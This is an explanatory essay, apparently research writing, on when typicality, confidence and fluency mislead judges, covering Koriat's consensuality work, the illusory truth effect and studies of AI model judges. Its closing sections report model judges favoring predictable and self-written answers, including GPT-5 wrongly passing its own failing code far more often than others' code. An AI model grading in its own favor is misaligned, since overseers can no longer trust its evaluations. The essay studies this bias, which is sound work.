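Suppose that 70% of the considerations people have about the capital of Australia favor Sydney (it is big, it is famous, it has the opera house) and 30% favor Canberra. Each of 1,000 people draws seven at random. Koriat's own calculations use samples of about this size, because people asked for their reasons list about three and probably have others that they can't put into words. The laws of probability then give the following split:

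| Considerations favoring the chosen answer | People choosing Sydney (wrong) | People choosing Canberra (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 227 | 97 |
| 5 of 7 | 318 | 25 |
| 6 of 7 | 247 | 4 |
| 7 of 7 | 82 | 0 |
| **Total** | **874** | **126** |

On average, 74% of a Sydney voter's considerations support their answer, compared with 61% for a Canberra voter, so the people who are wrong feel surer. Counting only the most confident people raises the error rate from 87% to 99%, because 329 of the 333 people with at least six considerations in agreement chose Sydney.

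If 70% of the pool had favored the right answer, the numbers would be the same with the column headings swapped, and nobody could tell from their own sample which case they were in. Koriat points out that people become sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia by the same process that makes them sure that Paris is the capital of France. Their confidence measures how likely they are to give the same answer again (reliability), but they treat it as a measure of how likely the answer is to be true (validity). In the 2008 experiment, students repeated 95% of their more confident answers and 74% of their less confident ones.

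The model can also explain the response times. Koriat adds a rule that people stop searching once three considerations in a row agree. In simulations with this rule, the majority answer takes fewer considerations to reach than the minority answer, so people presumably reach it sooner.

Another explanation, from research on attitudes, is that people with minority opinions hesitate because they feel pressure to conform. To test the self-consistency model within individuals, Koriat had three women do the word-matching task 20 times, on successive days where possible. All three were roughly two to six percentage points more confident when they gave their own more frequent answer to a word pair than when they gave their less frequent one. Pressure from others can't easily explain why someone would be less confident in the answer she herself gives less often.

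One of the model's predictions fails, however. A more lopsided pool should make the majority more confident and the minority less confident, so the two groups' confidence should move in opposite directions from question to question. In the 2008 data, it rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.69. Koriat suggests that people also feel more confident when a question brings a lot to mind, whichever answer they choose. If so, a familiar subject would raise confidence in both right and wrong answers.

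### Sixteen experiments and fifty states

*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) compiles 16 experiments, 11 from Koriat's own laboratory (including the 1976 and 2008 studies) and five by other researchers. Participants compared the lengths of lines, said whether Toronto or Venice is farther north (it is Venice), predicted other people's preferences, or tried to recognize sentences and words they had studied. In all 16, people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, except on misleading questions, where they were more confident in their wrong answers.

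Two of the 16 fit the consensuality principle less well than this suggests. In both, people studied lists of words and later judged whether closely related new words had been on them. They were right about the new words slightly more than half the time, but were more confident when they were wrong. Popularity can't explain this, because on average the wrong answer wasn't the popular one. Roediger and DeSoto, who ran the experiments, attribute it to how closely the new words resembled the studied ones, which is an effect of typical content.

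Koriat also ran a new experiment with 120 students and 124 questions. The majority answer was right for half of the questions and wrong for the other half, with majorities of similar size. The students got 69% of the first kind right and 31% of the second, but their average confidence was 70% on both. Across all the questions, a student was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one only about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. When Koriat counted the popular answer as the correct one, the figure rose to 59%.

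The results for state capitals are less clear-cut. *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the answers of 89 people to 50 statements such as "Chicago is the state capital of Illinois", each naming a state's largest city. On the 17 true statements, an extra ten percentage points of confidence was associated with a 7.6-point lower chance of being wrong. On the 33 false ones, where the truth is less intuitive, confidence had no detectable relationship with accuracy.

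Koriat's work might lead one to expect a reversal on those 33 statements, but the majority was right about nine of them, and a positive relationship there could have partly offset a negative one on the other 24. Some people had also presumably learned the capitals at school, and so knew the answer as surely as the student from Canberra did. The team also tried choosing the answer with the more confident supporters, which was wrong on 11 of the 50 statements, compared with 24 for the majority answer. So on at least 13 statements, a correct minority was, on average, more confident than the majority. The analysis of individual answers largely misses this because it sets aside that some people are both better informed and more confident overall. The greater confidence of these minorities counts against a strict version of the consensuality principle. Confidence can identify a correct minority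 when its members know the answer, but it does so unreliably.

A question can be hard without being misleading. The team also analyzed answers to 500 statements about school science, at five levels of difficulty. Confidence predicted accuracy at every level, although less than half as strongly at the hardest as at the easiest. Confidence apparently stops predicting accuracy altogether only when people share a reason to favor the wrong answer, such as the size of Chicago.

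### Are these just trick questions?

Koriat looked for questions that mislead people, but they are hard to find. Even after several rounds of pretesting, only 13 of the 105 questions in the 2008 experiment were consensually wrong. Other psychologists, including Gerd Gigerenzer, had already shown that the choice of questions can distort findings about confidence. In one of Gigerenzer's experiments, people answered 53% of informally chosen questions correctly and were strongly overconfident. With randomly sampled questions, they answered 72% correctly and the overconfidence disappeared.

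Koriat accepts that the reversal can't show how often confidence misleads people in daily life, but argues that it does show what confidence measures. As with Philadelphia and Harrisburg, only questions whose popular answer is wrong can separate popularity from truth, however rare such questions are. If people could sense directly whether they were right, they should be able to do so even on questions that most people get wrong.

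Misleading questions also occur when researchers don't deliberately include them. In three of the 16 experiments, students predicted other people's preferences, beliefs or attitudes, and Koriat did not try to include items they would get wrong. The majority still predicted wrongly on 18 of the 170 items. These were predictions about opinion, so the rate may well differ for factual questions.

### Confident and unanimous raters

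Human raters can't sense when a question is one that most people get wrong. In one of Koriat's line and shape experiments, people could bet money on their answers. On questions the majority got wrong, they bet more on their wrong answers than on their right ones, and lost money.

Agreement among raters is no safer as a guide, because they draw on much the same considerations. In the Australian example, each rater has an 87% chance of choosing Sydney. If five raters answer independently, the majority will choose Sydney 98% of the time. All five will agree on Sydney about half the time, and almost never on Canberra. Adding raters cancels out random mistakes but makes the majority more likely to repeat a shared one. The same arithmetic applies to majority voting among samples from a language model.

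Letting raters confer can entrench the mistake. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith report in *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) that people in the majority seldom change their votes while people in the minority often do, so the majority grows whether or not it is right. They also found that when people exchanged numerical estimates before voting, the vote could become less accurate even as the estimates improved. Koriat likewise reports that group discussion made answers more accurate when the most common answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

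The John Templeton Foundation's *The Crowding of Wisdom* describes work by Pfänder and colleagues, who found that people take a common answer to be accurate and the people who give it to be competent. Agreement did strongly predict accuracy in the team's simulations and human studies, so a developer who keeps only the confident, unanimous ratings will probably end up with cleaner data overall. But where raters share a misconception, this filter keeps the errors and discards the few correct ratings.

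None of these experiments had raters compare AI answers, and raters who can look things up are better placed than Koriat's students. A rater who looks up the capital of Australia has, like the student from Canberra, a reason to be sure that doesn't depend on the shared pool. When raters have no source to check, an evaluator needs more from them than votes and confidence. For example, raters can also predict how others will vote, and the "surprisingly popular" method uses those predictions to find questions that the majority got wrong.

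## When typicality is good evidence of truth

Most popular answers are right, so a judge who ignored typicality would throw away useful evidence. Reber and Unkelbach go further, arguing that people can be justified in believing a statement just because it is easy to take in. Their argument has four premises:

- Most of the statements that a person comes across are true.
- Coming across a statement makes it easier to process, by the same amount whether it is true or false.
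- The person has nothing better to go on, such as knowledge of the subject or of the source.
- A process that is right more often than chance justifies the beliefs it produces.

The last premise is a version of reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process behind it leads to truth. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. Reber and Unkelbach illustrate this with a study in which students said whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. German students, many of whom had heard only of San Diego, did better than American students, who knew both cities. Choosing the familiar name works because newspapers write more about bigger cities. A reliabilist would call the German students' belief justified even if none of them had thought of this.

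In *Fluency Heuristic*, Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008) found in four experiments that ease of recall can also serve as a proxy for real-world quantities.

### How the argument reaches 58%

Reber and Unkelbach start from Bayes' theorem, counting only statements that the person has met before:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{fluent}) = \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

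If exposure makes true and false statements equally fluent, the fluency terms cancel and the right-hand side reduces to $P(\text{true})$. A fluent statement is then more likely to be true than false if the person has encountered more true statements than false ones.

A person's accuracy also depends on how often they act on the cue. If a share $t$ of fluent statements is true, and the person judges a share $j$ of them true regardless of whether they are, then

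$$\text{accuracy} = tj + (1-t)(1-j)$$

Reber and Unkelbach took $j$ from an experiment in Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*. In the experiment, 71 students read 60 difficult statements and, half an hour later, judged the truth of those 60 and 60 new ones. Half of the 120 statements were true. The students judged 58.7% of the repeated statements true. Reber and Unkelbach round this to 60% and assume, for illustration, that 90% of fluent statements are true. Out of 100 fluent statements, a person who judges 60% of fluent statements true correctly accepts 54 of the 90 true ones and correctly rejects four of the ten false ones, for an accuracy of 58%.

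The table gives the result for other shares of true statements, alongside the accuracy of someone who believes every fluent statement.

| Fluent statements that are true | Accuracy when judging 60% true | Accuracy when judging all true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 58% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 45% | 25% |

Someone who randomly called 60% of the statements true would also score 58%. The accuracy comes entirely from the assumption that most statements are true, and ease doesn't help separate familiar truths from familiar falsehoods. Reber and Unkelbach point out that people tend to match their choices to the odds instead of always choosing the likelier option, which explains why they don't believe everything and score 90%.

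The 58.7% is also an imperfect measure of how much people rely on ease. Reber and Unkelbach compare it with 50%, but people inclined to answer "true" to anything would also exceed 50%. The rate for new statements would be a better baseline. Because half the experiment's statements were false, trusting the familiar ones couldn't have made the students more accurate.

### Are most familiar statements true?

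Reber and Unkelbach give reasons to expect that most statements people meet are true, though they have no count. A fact has one true version and many possible false ones. People who misremember the height of the Great Pyramid will give different wrong figures, so the correct figure should come up more often than any single wrong one. Speakers also usually say what they believe. Reber and Unkelbach cite a comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia and a professionally maintained database, which found errors in under 2% of cases on both, though reference works are a favorable sample. *Judging Truth*, a review of how people decide what to believe, likewise holds that most claims are true and that this is why people readily accept them.

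People themselves are more pessimistic. In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025) asked 265 UK adults what percentage of people they expected to lie to them in any given interaction, and the average answer was 37%. That isn't an estimate of how many statements are false, since liars also say many true things. But if 37% of fluent statements were false, the person in Reber and Unkelbach's example would be right about 53% of the time.

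Whether fluency is good evidence of truth also depends on which statements one counts. A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper considered all possible statements, not just those a person has encountered. Suppose that one in 1,000 is true, and that a person finds a third of the true statements fluent but only one in 1,000 of the false ones. Out of three million statements, 3,000 would be true. The person would find 1,000 of those fluent, along with 2,997 false ones, so only about a quarter of the fluent statements would be true.

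By the better-than-chance standard, believing fluent statements would no longer be justified. Yet fluency is much stronger evidence here than in Reber and Unkelbach's example. It raises the probability of truth from 0.1% to 25%, whereas in their example every statement the person has met has a 90% probability of being true, however easy it feels. So typicality can be strong evidence for an answer that is still probably wrong. For example, a state's largest city is far more likely to be its capital than a town picked at random, but it is the capital in only 17 of the 50 US states.

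Reber and Unkelbach reply that only statements a person has already come across matter, because their question is whether the person may believe those statements. That is reasonable for everyday belief, but someone grading answers needs to know how often typical answers are right for the kind of question being graded, and neither calculation gives that figure.

The setting also matters. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, note that being told something, even by a stranger, is normally a reason to believe it. Reading the same claim in a true-or-false quiz gives no such reason, because the quiz-writer may be testing whether the reader can spot a falsehood.

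### Whether people adjust

If people have learned to trust familiar statements because most are true, they should trust them less when most are false. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) tested this in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* with almost 5,000 people. Over three rounds, participants said whether they would like, comment on or share 16 news headlines. Twelve of the headlines were true for one group, and only four for the other. Participants then rated their belief in 18 headlines, six of which they had seen before. In both groups, three of those six were true and three were false, so any difference between the groups in the effect of repetition had to come from what people had learned about the source.

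Repetition raised belief much less in the group that had seen mostly false headlines. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* also reports that most people in that group showed no effect, and that some came to believe repeated headlines less. In another experiment, with 2,484 people, the statements came from Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Trust in the speaker predicted the effect of repetition better than the other factors the researchers examined, including how plausible or surprising the statement was.

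Orchinik and colleagues also model why repetition can be evidence of truth. A source that is usually right but sometimes makes mistakes is unlikely to make the same mistake twice, so a claim it repeats is more likely to be true. Suppose a witness answers yes-or-no questions correctly four times in five, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. After one "yes", the odds that yes is correct are 4 to 1. If the witness checks again from scratch and still says yes, the odds rise to 16 to 1, but if someone replays a recording of the first answer, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

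A general warning seems to reduce the effect of repetition on judged truth less than direct experience of a bad source does. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) compared experiments that warned people that some statements might be false with experiments that did not. On a scale similar to Cohen's $d$, the effect of repetition was 0.34 with a warning before the first reading and 0.44 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. A warning before the final judgment made almost no difference (0.38 and 0.37). Most people already know that some statements are false, and these warnings may have told them little about how many to expect.

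Reber and Unkelbach concede that their argument fails for advertising and political campaigns, which repeat claims to persuade. People don't seem to allow for this. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025) found that repetition raised belief whether people's exposure to advertising was high or low. The effect disappeared when people considered the statements' accuracy on first reading. That is encouraging for grading answers, since graders are supposed to consider accuracy from the start.

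### Does the truth feel easier?

Reber and Unkelbach assume, to be cautious, that exposure makes true and false statements equally easy to process. But they suggest that a false statement might be harder to process because it fits less well with what a person already knows. If so, ease of processing would help people tell familiar truths from familiar falsehoods, and the case for relying on it would be stronger.

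*Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments with 712 people in total. Participants found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, and correct calculations easier to read and listen to than incorrect ones. In another experiment, truth made statements easier to process regardless of how familiar they were. But when participants didn't know whether statements were true, they found the true ones no easier to read than the false ones.

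So ease of reading seems to depend on what people believe rather than what is true. Ease is informative only about statements whose truth they already know, where they don't need it. Someone who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia would presumably find that sentence easier to read than the correct one. These experiments compared readers' impressions of individual statements, so they don't rule out a link between ease and truth arising because people hear true statements more often.

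*Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, 2019) gives the equal-exposure assumption some indirect support. The study measured whether people believed statements, not how easy they were to process. But if poor fit with existing knowledge kept a statement from becoming easy to process, we would expect repetition to increase belief in implausible statements less.

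### When the judge has other evidence

Reber and Unkelbach's calculation leaves out factual knowledge and the trustworthiness of the source. It therefore fairly describes someone answering obscure trivia questions, but not a grader who has a reference book or can check a calculation. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* found that people do not reliably ignore how easy a claim is to process, even when they know the relevant facts.

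Knowing why something is easy to process can help people judge it. *About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets* (Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl, 2013) describes research in which people gave essays higher marks when the handwriting was easier to read. Legibility stopped affecting the marks when the researchers told people that it makes an essay easier to process.

The better-than-chance standard is also too low for grading. Goldman's rule requires a high share of beliefs to be true, and Reber and Unkelbach count any share above 50% as high enough. A teacher who graded 58% of exam answers correctly would meet that threshold but still get 42% wrong. Even a generally reliable cue doesn't justify ignoring better evidence about a particular answer.

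Relying on typicality becomes a bias when a judge gives it more weight than it adds to their other evidence. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one common and one unusual, and that the common answer is right four times in five on questions of this kind. The prior odds are then 4 to 1 for the common answer. The judge checks a calculation and gets a result that is ten times as likely if the unusual answer is right. Multiplying the odds gives

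$$\frac{P(\text{unusual answer is right})}{P(\text{common answer is right})} = \frac{1}{4} \times 10 = 2.5$$

so the unusual answer is about 71% likely to be right. But suppose that it still looks odd to the judge, who takes this as a further reason for doubt. If the oddness reflects only how rare such answers are, the prior odds have already accounted for it. Counting it again gives $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} \times 10 = 0.625$, and the unusual answer's probability falls to about 38%.

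| Times the judge counts typicality | Odds for the unusual answer | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Once (correct) | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Twice | 0.625 to 1 | 38% |
| Three times | 0.16 to 1 | 14% |

Ignoring typicality is also a mistake, and in this example it makes the judge overconfident in the unusual answer. Counting typicality twice changes the verdict only if the evidence favors the unusual answer by between 4 to 1 and 16 to 1. If the evidence is weaker, careful and biased judges both favor the common answer, and if it is stronger, both accept the unusual one. So a test that gives judges either no useful evidence or overwhelming evidence could easily miss this bias.

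A judge may also count typicality twice by asking a colleague who knows only the common answer. The colleague's agreement has the same source as the judge's first impression, even though it feels like new evidence.

Typicality deserves no weight when the judge knows that an answer is typical for reasons unrelated to truth. Reber and Unkelbach give the example of Chernobyl, which people recognize because of its nuclear accident. Someone who knows this has no reason to infer that it is a large city. Similarly, a judge who knows that people name Philadelphia as Pennsylvania's capital because it is big learns nothing more about the capital when another hundred people name it.

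### Where the common answer is usually wrong

The prior odds have to come from similar questions, and a judge's everyday experience may be a poor source of them. Test-writers often remove questions that almost everyone gets right, since those barely separate strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose the common answer is right on 800 of 1,000 questions, and a test-writer removes 760 of those 800. The common answer is then right on only 40 of the remaining 240 questions, or 17%. The prior odds have gone from 4 to 1 for the common answer to 5 to 1 against it. By the same calculation as before, the unusual answer would now be about 98% likely, not 71%.

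Greifeneder and colleagues point out that psychologists deliberately pick questions on which ease misleads people. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked whether "r" is more often the first or the third letter of English words. People chose the first, because words are easier to recall by their first letter, but "r" is more often third. Only eight consonants are more common in the third position, however. For 14 others, the first position is more common, so the same shortcut would have given the right answer.

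Familiarity can mislead people about new discoveries. If surveyors found tomorrow that the accepted height of the Great Pyramid was wrong, the old figure would be familiar to many people and the correct one to nobody. Reber and Unkelbach say their argument doesn't cover statements people are meeting for the first time, and that a reason to believe familiar statements isn't a reason to disbelieve new ones. A judge may still be right to doubt most surprising claims if most of those submitted are false, but can't use unfamiliarity to pick out the real discoveries, because all the claims are unfamiliar.

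Widespread misconceptions undermine the argument that true statements get repeated more than false ones. That argument works if people's errors are scattered. If 40% of people give the right answer and the other 60% are divided evenly among 20 wrong ones, the right answer is the most common by far. If all 60% make the same mistake, that mistake is the most common answer. Reber and Unkelbach allow for this, saying that true statements should prevail "unless a specific falsehood is established". The wrong answers "Philadelphia" and "Sydney" are examples of established falsehoods.

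Uneven coverage can have a similar effect even when every report is true. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1978 study in which people judged how often homicide and stomach cancer cause death. Stomach cancer killed about five times as many people, but the news covered homicide much more, so the deaths people had read about were a poor sample of all deaths.

### When fluent text costs almost nothing

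Polished writing used to take education and effort, which gave readers some reason to think the writer had also taken care over the facts. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that generative AI has broken this connection by letting people produce fluent prose with almost no effort, while readers still trust it as if it had taken work.

Suppose that 80% of accurate articles used to be well written, compared with 40% of inaccurate ones. Good writing would then have doubled the odds that an article was accurate. If AI makes 98% of both kinds well written, good writing no longer changes the odds. This would be true even if AI-written articles were as accurate as human ones, because good writing is evidence of accuracy only when accurate articles are more likely to be well written than inaccurate ones.

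In an experiment with 81 people, *Beyond "Made with AI"* found no reliable difference between ratings of fluent AI falsehoods (average 6.28) and true text (average 5.78). With so few people, a modest difference could have gone undetected. The result also doesn't show that fluency misled them, since readers with no way to check may do just as badly with clumsy falsehoods.

Translation allows a more direct comparison of fluency and accuracy, since a translation can read well and still misrepresent the original. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) scored paragraphs on how little they read like translations and on how faithful they were to the source. The correlation was −0.04 overall (−0.09 for paragraphs under 100 words and −0.02 for longer ones), so fluency gave almost no indication of faithfulness. Human translations were more often fluent than those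 from Google Translate or TranslateGemma, a translation model, but they varied more in faithfulness, on which the machine translations mostly scored high. However, software estimated both qualities, and faithfulness to a novel isn't the same as factual truth.

Neither study measured whether fluency has become a worse guide to truth over time, so the decline is still an inference, though a reasonable one for polish. Repetition may be losing value too. Ten writers who each check a fact provide ten pieces of evidence, but ten articles generated by the same model may all repeat one mistake. (The Condorcet jury theorem, which explains how a majority can be more accurate than its members, depends on similar independence.)

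Labeling text as AI-generated doesn't solve the problem, because the label identifies the text's source, not its accuracy. *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which such labels made even true or human-written headlines seem less accurate. The paper proposes a signal that requires a system to do extra work verifying what it generates. When the signal was correct, it greatly improved readers' ability to tell true text from false ($d = 1.82$).

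## Do model judges overrate predictable text?

Language models learn to predict text, so a model that grades answers might score predictable ones too highly. Several studies have found this in quality scores. Few studies have measured both predictability and the acceptance of false answers, so it is less clear that one leads to the other. The best evidence that model judges accept false answers comes from experiments with plausible explanations, which aren't quite the same as predictable text.

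### Scores that rise with likelihood

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, define likelihood bias as overrating likely texts and underrating unlikely ones, compared with human scores. For each text, they subtracted the human score from the judge's score, after rescaling the two to have the same average and range. They then checked whether this difference grew with the text's log-likelihood:

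$$\text{BiasScore} = \rho(\text{log-likelihood},\ \text{judge's score} - \text{human score})$$

Here $\rho$ is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Zero means no bias, and a positive number means the judge overrates likely text.

The judges were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, both now long superseded. They graded English sentences based on database entries and corrections of ungrammatical sentences. BiasScore was positive for both models on every criterion. Overall, it was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 on the first task, and 0.43 and 0.21 on the second. (GPT-3.5's own likelihoods weren't available, so the researchers used Llama 2's for both judges.)

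Likelihood is a sensible guide to whether a sentence is fluent, but a poor guide to whether it covers all the data. Yet on the first task, GPT-3.5's bias was stronger for data coverage (0.40) than for fluency (0.26). For correctness, the criterion closest to truth, GPT-3.5's bias was 0.36 and Llama 2's was 0.21.

Ohi and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. Each prompt included eight example texts with their human scores. At first they chose these examples at random, then they replaced them with the eight that showed the bias most strongly, which were likely texts that the judge had overrated and unlikely ones that it had underrated. On the first task, Llama 2's overall BiasScore fell from 0.17 to 0.02 and GPT-3.5's from 0.38 to 0.32, though both changes narrowly missed statistical significance. Llama 2's bias on correctness disappeared, while GPT-3.5's hardly changed.

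Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4's ratings of 1,600 news article summaries. They grouped the summaries by GPT-4's rating and calculated each group's average perplexity, then did the same with human experts' ratings.

| Criterion | GPT-4: rated 2 | GPT-4: rated 5 | Experts: rated 2 | Experts: rated 5 |
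|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Factual consistency with the article | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |

Both GPT-4 and the experts gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries. This tendency was much stronger in GPT-4 for coherence and relevance, but only slightly stronger for fluency. For factual consistency, the result depends on which ratings are compared. From a rating of 2 to a rating of 5, perplexity fell by 1.55 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for the experts, but from 1 to 5 it fell by about one point for both. The study therefore gives good evidence that GPT-4 overrated the writing quality of predictable summaries, but much weaker evidence that it overrated their accuracy.

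### Is predictable text simply better?

Good writers avoid clumsy phrases and irrelevant details, which also makes their text more predictable. A judge might give predictable text high scores just because it is good. Comparing the judge with human raters addresses the simplest version of this objection, since humans should also score good text highly.

However, a judge that picks the better answer more often than the human raters do can look biased. Suppose the more predictable of two answers is the better one 70% of the time. Raters who pick the better answer 75% of the time will pick the predictable one 60% of the time. A judge that picks the better answer 95% of the time will pick the predictable one 68% of the time, even though predictability itself has no effect on its choices. A judge that exaggerates differences in quality could get a positive BiasScore for a similar reason.

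GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 probably weren't better judges than the human raters, and the attempt to reduce their bias is further evidence of this. If they had relied on likelihood only as far as it indicates quality, relying on it less should have made them agree less with the human scores. But as their bias fell on the first task, GPT-3.5's correlation with human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.58 and Llama 2's from 0.40 to 0.46, although only GPT-3.5's increase was statistically significant. The new examples used to reduce the bias may also have helped the judges in other ways.

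Stureborg and colleagues also found that GPT-4 tended to rate summaries as more coherent when the original article was more predictable. The articles behind summaries it rated 2 had an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those it rated 5. The experts' ratings didn't show this pattern (7.67 and 7.63), so the difficulty of summarizing unpredictable articles probably doesn't explain it.

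Human raters may also favor predictable text, and there is some evidence of this in the data used to train models. If so, these comparisons would underestimate the model judges' bias, because they measure only how much it exceeds the human raters' bias.

### Do judges favor their own text because it is familiar?

Model judges often rate their own answers more highly than others do, a bias called self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured it with conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested.

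An unbiased judge would probably show some of that gap too. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so the other 12% may include many close calls and careless votes, where a good judge would often disagree with the voter.

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that model judges favor their own text because it has low perplexity, meaning that it is predictable to them. They sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity, then compared how often a judge chose its own answer with how often it chose another model's answer that had the same perplexity advantage. The rates were similar for four of the six models they could test, which suggests that these judges favored predictable text regardless of who wrote it.

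But the six did not include GPT-4, which had shown by far the clearest self-preference, because its perplexities weren't available. And one of the six, oasst-pythia-12b, favored predictable text more than people did but slightly underrated its own answers. The familiarity account predicts that it would overrate them, since these models generally found their own text more predictable.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of familiarity by checking whether model judges favor answers from other models in their own family. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families answered 194 open-ended prompts, and a judge from each family compared the answers. No judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers to those of other families, but so did most other judges, because Qwen's answers were the best. Awuni and colleagues therefore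 compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the possible support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. Across the four families, answers received an average of 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other judges.

Same-family answers were also much more predictable to the judge, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other answers. In a statistical model that controlled for quality, style and length, same-family answers had about 35% higher odds of support (coefficient 0.299). Adding the judge's log-likelihood for each answer reduced the difference to about 12% (coefficient 0.116), which was still statistically significant.

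Familiarity could therefore account for much of the preference, but this study can't show that it is the cause. Models in the same family share training data and habits of style. This could make a model both better at predicting a related model's answer and more likely to rate it highly, even if predictability itself had no effect on the rating. Awuni and colleagues say a direct test would vary predictability while keeping quality fixed.

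Comparing judges on the same answers also cancels out any preference they share. If all four families overrated conventional answers to the same degree, the same-family advantage would be zero. The study measures favoritism between families, but it could miss a typicality bias that every model has.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared outputs of similar predictability. Their judges decided whether an output met a particular requirement. In two of the three benchmarks, a program could check the answer. IFEval has requirements such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has tests that code must pass. For each judge, the researchers divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failing outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

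If familiarity explained self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 among outputs the judge found equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues checked this for nine models whose perplexities they could calculate. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective requirements, and 0.94 on IFEval. Only the coding result counts strongly against the familiarity account. Even that result doesn't rule out familiarity, because predictability still varies within the quarter and a judge's own outputs may have been the most predictable. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for a reliable comparison.

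A judge's recognition of its own output may matter too. When Pombal and colleagues asked the judges which outputs they had written, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognized and 0.72 for those it didn't. But a judge may recognize its code by the same features that make the code predictable to it, so this comparison can't fully separate recognition from familiarity.

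In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story ideas from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model did this 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Their tastes were distinct enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

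Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores, but other judges also scored some of these selections highly. After controlling for quality and each judge's strictness, the researchers estimated a self-preference of 0.18 points. The estimate fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. When the researchers kept all ten judges but let self-preference vary between them, they also found no significant average effect, although individual judges differed considerably.

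So familiar choices weren't enough to make the judges favor their own selections. But Chae and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, and every sentence came from the same list, so the result doesn't show whether familiar wording produces self-preference. They also estimated quality from the judges' own scores, so their controls, like Awuni's comparison, couldn't detect a taste for conventional stories that the judges shared.

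In a second experiment, the researchers told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Judges gave scores 0.43 points higher under the first label, while the true author made no detectable difference. Familiarity can't explain this, because the selections were the same under both labels. In a similar test on research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility. Labels don't explain self-preference in ordinary evaluations, though, because judges there usually don't know who wrote an answer unless they recognize it.

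### From high scores to false answers

Most of this evidence concerns quality rather than accuracy. A Chatbot Arena voter picks the better answer, which needn't be the more accurate one, and story ideas can't be true or false. The coding results do concern accuracy, because a judge that passes failing code has made a factual error. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code failed, compared with an average of 2% for code by unrelated models. Strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, but the gap remained large at most levels of difficulty. However, the perplexity analysis of nine models didn't include GPT-5, so these errors show self-preference but not that predictability caused it.

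*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how predictable answers were when model judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to an exam question. The two answers were sometimes in different languages. To keep style from affecting perplexity, the measure of predictability, the researchers rewrote each answer in the judge's usual style and counted only the words that carried the answer. Their measure is therefore closer to typical content than to typical wording.

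The more predictable an answer was compared with its rival, the more the judge favored it, but the correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4 in size. Squared, that means perplexity, the measure of predictability, accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in the judge's preferences. When the question was in English, most judges also leaned towards the English answer, whether or not it was correct. Perplexity explained less of the bias against languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, than of the bias against Chinese.

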